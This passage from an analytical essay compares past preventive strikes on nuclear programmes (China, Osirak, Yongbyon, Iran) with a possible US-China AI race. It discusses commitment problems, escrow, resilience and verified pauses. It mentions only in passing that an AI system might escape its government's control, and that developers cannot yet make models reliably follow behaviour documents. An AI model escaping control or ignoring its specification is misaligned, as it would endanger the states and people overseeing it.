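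In the model's terms, officials had lowered their estimate of *p*₂ and doubted that *q* was high. They were right about *q*, because American intelligence was looking for a plutonium bomb, but China's first device used uranium from a plant whose progress the Americans had misjudged. Bombers could have destroyed the plutonium facilities without preventing the test.

#### Iraq, 1981

Israel faced a much weaker opponent and had a visible target. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was about to start operating. All the aircraft returned, and Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, didn't retaliate militarily. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, with the United States voting in favor of the condemnation.

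The strike seems to have made Iraq more determined to build a bomb, although it looked like a clear success. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) uses Iraqi sources to argue that the programme lacked direction and resources before the attack. After it, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and backed a secret effort to enrich uranium. Khidir Hamza, who worked in the programme, later said that it grew from 400 scientists and technologists before the attack to 7,000 afterwards. His testimony may be unreliable, because some of his other claims about Iraqi weapons proved wrong, but inspectors did find a large hidden programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

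Israel closed off one route to a bomb, and Iraq still had no nuclear weapon ten years later, so supporters of the strike can reasonably say that it gained time. But outsiders could see Osirak, and international inspectors had access to it, whereas the later programme was secret. It took a lost war and intrusive inspections to end that programme. Whether a strike destroys its target is therefore a poor measure of *q*, which depends on whether the rival gives up or starts again somewhere harder to find.

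#### North Korea, 1994

In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon that could have given it enough plutonium for several bombs. The Pentagon prepared a strike plan and was confident that it could destroy the site. But North Korea could retaliate with thousands of artillery pieces near the border, within reach of millions of people in Seoul. Military planners estimated that the first 90 days of a war could kill or injure 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers.

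Former president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang in June and came back with an offer to freeze North Korea's nuclear programme. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea stopped producing plutonium in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs. The deal held back plutonium production for about eight years. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

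The prospect of a destructive war made a deal more attractive, as the model would predict, but didn't make the promises reliable. Each side accused the other of breaking its word, and the promised reactors were years behind schedule. The deal's failure doesn't show that a strike would have been better, because a strike in 1994 would have risked war on the Korean peninsula to prevent a bomb in 2006.

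#### Iran, from Stuxnet to the strikes of 2025

Within 15 years, governments tried sabotage, a deal and bombing to curb Iran's nuclear programme. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. It delayed the programme with very little loss of life, but Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued to expand.

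The 2015 agreement did much more while it lasted. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, limited how far it enriched uranium and accepted inspections. The time it would have needed to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. In return, other governments lifted sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, a "snapback" procedure could restore the UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them off.

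President Trump left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. He argued that the main limits would expire too soon and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021, close to weapons grade. The model is mainly about promises by the rising state, but here the stronger state withdrew first, which gave Iran little reason to expect the next American promise to last longer.

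Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists on 13 June 2025, and American bombers hit three sites on 22 June. Trump said the attack had "obliterated" them. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that Iran's nuclear program had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran then restricted inspections, and inspectors could no longer verify the location of roughly 440 kilograms of its most highly enriched uranium. The strikes did not settle the dispute, and the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again by the following February.

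#### What the wider record shows

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) examine every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another state's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. They find that attacks and serious plans are more likely when the two states have fought each other before, when their foreign policy interests differ widely and when the country building the bomb is highly autocratic.

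This suggests that leaders respond to who is gaining power as well as to how much power they are gaining. The United States didn't plan to bomb Britain's nuclear programme, though a British bomb could have done as much damage as a Chinese one. The dataset is limited because such cases are rare and some governments may have kept their deliberations secret. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011) also compared the results of attacks and found that some caused useful delays while others had little effect.

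### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In the main nuclear cases, a stronger state considered attacking a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons yet. In AI, the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and the United States, already the stronger, seems to be rising fastest. In the model, this greatly weakens the case for attacking the leader. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is already 0.5 and would rise to 0.9. Even a strike that is certain to work prevents a future loss of only 0.36, while the attacker gives up 0.70 by fighting. In the two-period version with *d* at 0.9, a strike on an equal can't be worthwhile, even if the war does the attacker no damage. It can be worthwhile only if the loss would last much longer, as in Fearon's version.

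Outsiders can also monitor a nuclear programme more easily than an AI project. It needs special materials that inspectors can weigh, and other countries can detect a test explosion from far away. An AI project uses chips that shops and hospitals also use, and it may have no equivalent of a test explosion.

AI also earns money at every stage of development. North Korea could give up its plutonium in return for fuel oil, but the United States would have to give up part of a growing industry, and companies and investors would resist. However, a leading country could make a deal easier by offering others access to medicines or computing long before it reached superintelligence, whereas an unfinished bomb has no such benefits to share.

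The biggest difference between an AI project and a bomb is that the AI project may endanger the country that builds it. A bomb doesn't choose its own targets, so it mainly threatens other people. An AI system that its government can't control threatens that government too, which can give rivals a common reason to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. The model includes the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, uncertainty about the technology and the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do. If that harm is great enough, each state can prefer a moratorium out of self-interest. But this affects leaders' choices only if they believe in the danger.

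### What leaders believe

The model treats *p*₂, *q* and *c* as known numbers, but a leader has to estimate them. In mid-September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, put President Trump on speakerphone at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", IBTimes UK reports. He also said that "we have to be careful", but that this didn't mean stopping an industry.

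Trump dismissed a risk that some of the people building the technology took very seriously. Sanger and Volz report that by that month, more than 1,300 computer scientists had called for the industry to slow down and the government to step in. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10 percent. This is a personal estimate that nobody can verify, and other experts think such fears are exaggerated.

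Trump also thinks AI will decide which country is strongest, so he sees a great deal to lose if China wins. He dismisses the fear that nobody will control the system, a danger both countries share, which leaves him focused on the danger that divides them. For now he believes the United States is well ahead, which gives him no reason to strike. These beliefs could become dangerous if an adviser told him that China was about to overtake the United States.

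Taking unlikely dangers seriously can also push leaders toward force. Sanger and Volz recall the "1 percent doctrine" of Vice President Dick Cheney, who held after the September 2001 attacks that the government had to act on even a remote chance of nuclear terrorism. Similar reasoning helped the Bush administration justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where it found no active nuclear programme. Someone who accepts a 10 percent risk of extinction from AI could use it to argue for a treaty or for an airstrike. The choice depends on whether they believe the other side would keep an agreement.

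A president's beliefs also affect what officials are willing to tell him. Michael Garcia, who left the American cybersecurity agency CISA in June, told Sanger and Volz there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He said technology executives had called Trump to object to possible policies, some of which the government then changed or dropped. Other former officials said some people in the administration wanted to do more about safety but didn't want to cross him. If that is right, Trump may hear the arguments for racing more often than the arguments for caution.

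### The race with China and public opinion

Believing in an AI race can help create one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A crash programme in the United States could change that by showing Chinese leaders how much Washington valued winning. They would then have more reason to race, or to consider stopping the American project by force.

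American leaders can't assume that China isn't racing, since it could hide a serious project or start one later. But they can prepare for that possibility by protecting American laboratories and watching China's progress, without announcing a sprint or telling China that the winner will take everything.

The public seems unhappy with current policy. A University of Massachusetts poll found that 23 percent of Americans thought Trump had handled AI well and 57 percent thought he had handled it poorly, according to IBTimes UK. The question doesn't show what respondents would prefer. Some may want a pause, while others may worry about jobs or about data centres being built near them. Sanger and Volz describe the data centres as the main AI issue that many members of Congress had heard about before September.

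Elections also affected some of the nuclear decisions, though it is hard to say how much. In 1964 Johnson was campaigning as the cautious candidate, and an unprovoked attack on China weeks before the vote would have undermined that image. Israel bombed Osirak three weeks before an election, and the opposition accused Prime Minister Menachem Begin of seeking votes, which he denied. A popular strike on a weak country may help a leader at home, but a strike on a nuclear power could bring retaliation against the voters.

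Congress may not be able to restrain a president who wants to act quickly. The Trump administration said it didn't need congressional approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran, and some members disagreed. The incoming Democratic majority could hold hearings or cut off funding, but a short attack might be over before it did either.

### How a leading state could make its promises believable

If the commitment problem makes rivals consider force, the leading state can reduce the danger by making promises that are hard to break. In the worked example, the worried state would accept peace if it could count on about 36 percent of the prize in the second period instead of 10 percent. The rising state would also prefer this division to war. But once it was stronger, it could gain another 26 percent of the prize by breaking its promise, so the penalty would have to be at least that large.

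In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might promise restraint in its use of powerful AI. They consider a country that gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it can get its way against every rival and keep that position. Under this narrow promise, the United States could keep its AI systems and its lead but would commit not to use them to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is likely, but a rival might attack because it believed in one.

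In the basic model, a leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. An aggressive state would gain *V* by dominating the rival but incur a penalty *m* for breaking its promise of peace. The rival can safely believe the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If *m* were smaller, an aggressive state could promise peace, wait until it was dominant, and then break the promise and accept the penalty.

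In an ordinary crisis, a government can show that it is serious by spending money on moving troops. Spending money in advance does little to show that a state on its way to dominance will be restrained later. An aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an early war than a restrained one does, so it would spend the same amount. Other governments can tell the two apart only if the cost depends on what the state does later.

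Patell and Guest identify two further difficulties. Powerful AI could make a country so rich and strong that a penalty that looks huge today would hardly matter to it. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may want more once they have more power. Even a sincere promise from one president therefore gives China little evidence of what the next will do. Trump's withdrawal from the Iran deal, which his predecessor had signed, gives foreign governments good reason to worry about this.

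#### Measures the United States could take now

The simplest measure is for the president to promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the president's reputation. This is weak by itself, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it. Regular diplomacy can give rivals some further evidence of American intentions, and can help the United States learn whether they believe the promise before they decide to attack.

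Institutions could make the promise harder to break. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and it could close the gaps that let an administration keep covert operations secret from most members. The Defense Department could let more members see its most secret weapons programmes when AI helped design the weapons. Developers could also write respect for sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. But they can't yet make a model follow such a document reliably, and a government that controlled the model's weights could train the rule out.

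These measures seem most useful when a rival is unsure how great the threat is. If Chinese leaders see only a modest chance that the United States will gain decisive power and misuse it, reducing that chance slightly might be enough to keep them from attacking. But if they are already convinced that it will, a new consultation rule in Congress is unlikely to change their minds. Patell and Guest reach much the same conclusion.

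Private companies build the most capable American systems, but foreign governments may not see those companies as separate from the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American national power. A promise by the US government would therefore have to cover anything it could later buy or take from a company.

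#### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

Stronger guarantees would require the United States to give up some control. One possibility is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and releases it only if the promise is kept. The United States could put many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

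For escrow to work, the host would have to act before American forces could recover the chips, and the United States would have to value the chips more than dominance. The chips would also become an obvious target for anyone who wanted to slow American AI development. Still, escrow has an advantage over a promise because the penalty doesn't depend on voters or foreign opinion.

Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", which are weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike. They compare this automatic penalty to the snapback in the Iran deal. The comparison shows a weakness, since snapback could punish Iran but did nothing to keep the United States in the agreement. An automatic system might also act on a false signal, or an enemy might trick it into disabling American defences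 before an attack. Patell and Guest acknowledge that these ideas are far from anything Washington would accept today.

Even a perfect promise of restraint wouldn't address the danger of an AI system escaping control. For that, the United States would have to show that its safety measures worked or agree not to build the system yet.

#### Reducing what a rival has to fear

A country can also have less reason to attack if it becomes less vulnerable to a rival's lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry and propose greater resilience as a way to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. In the model, a country that can survive its rival's breakthrough faces a smaller rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂. Resilience has the advantage of not depending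 on trust, though each side might mistake the other's stronger defences for preparations to attack.

If the two countries agree to pause instead, each has to discover cheating before the cheater's lead becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models such an agreement with public review dates and assumes that growing computing power limits the time left to respond. It finds that verified safety research can extend that time. A pause negotiated early would therefore give inspectors more time to catch a violation and leaders more time to respond without force.
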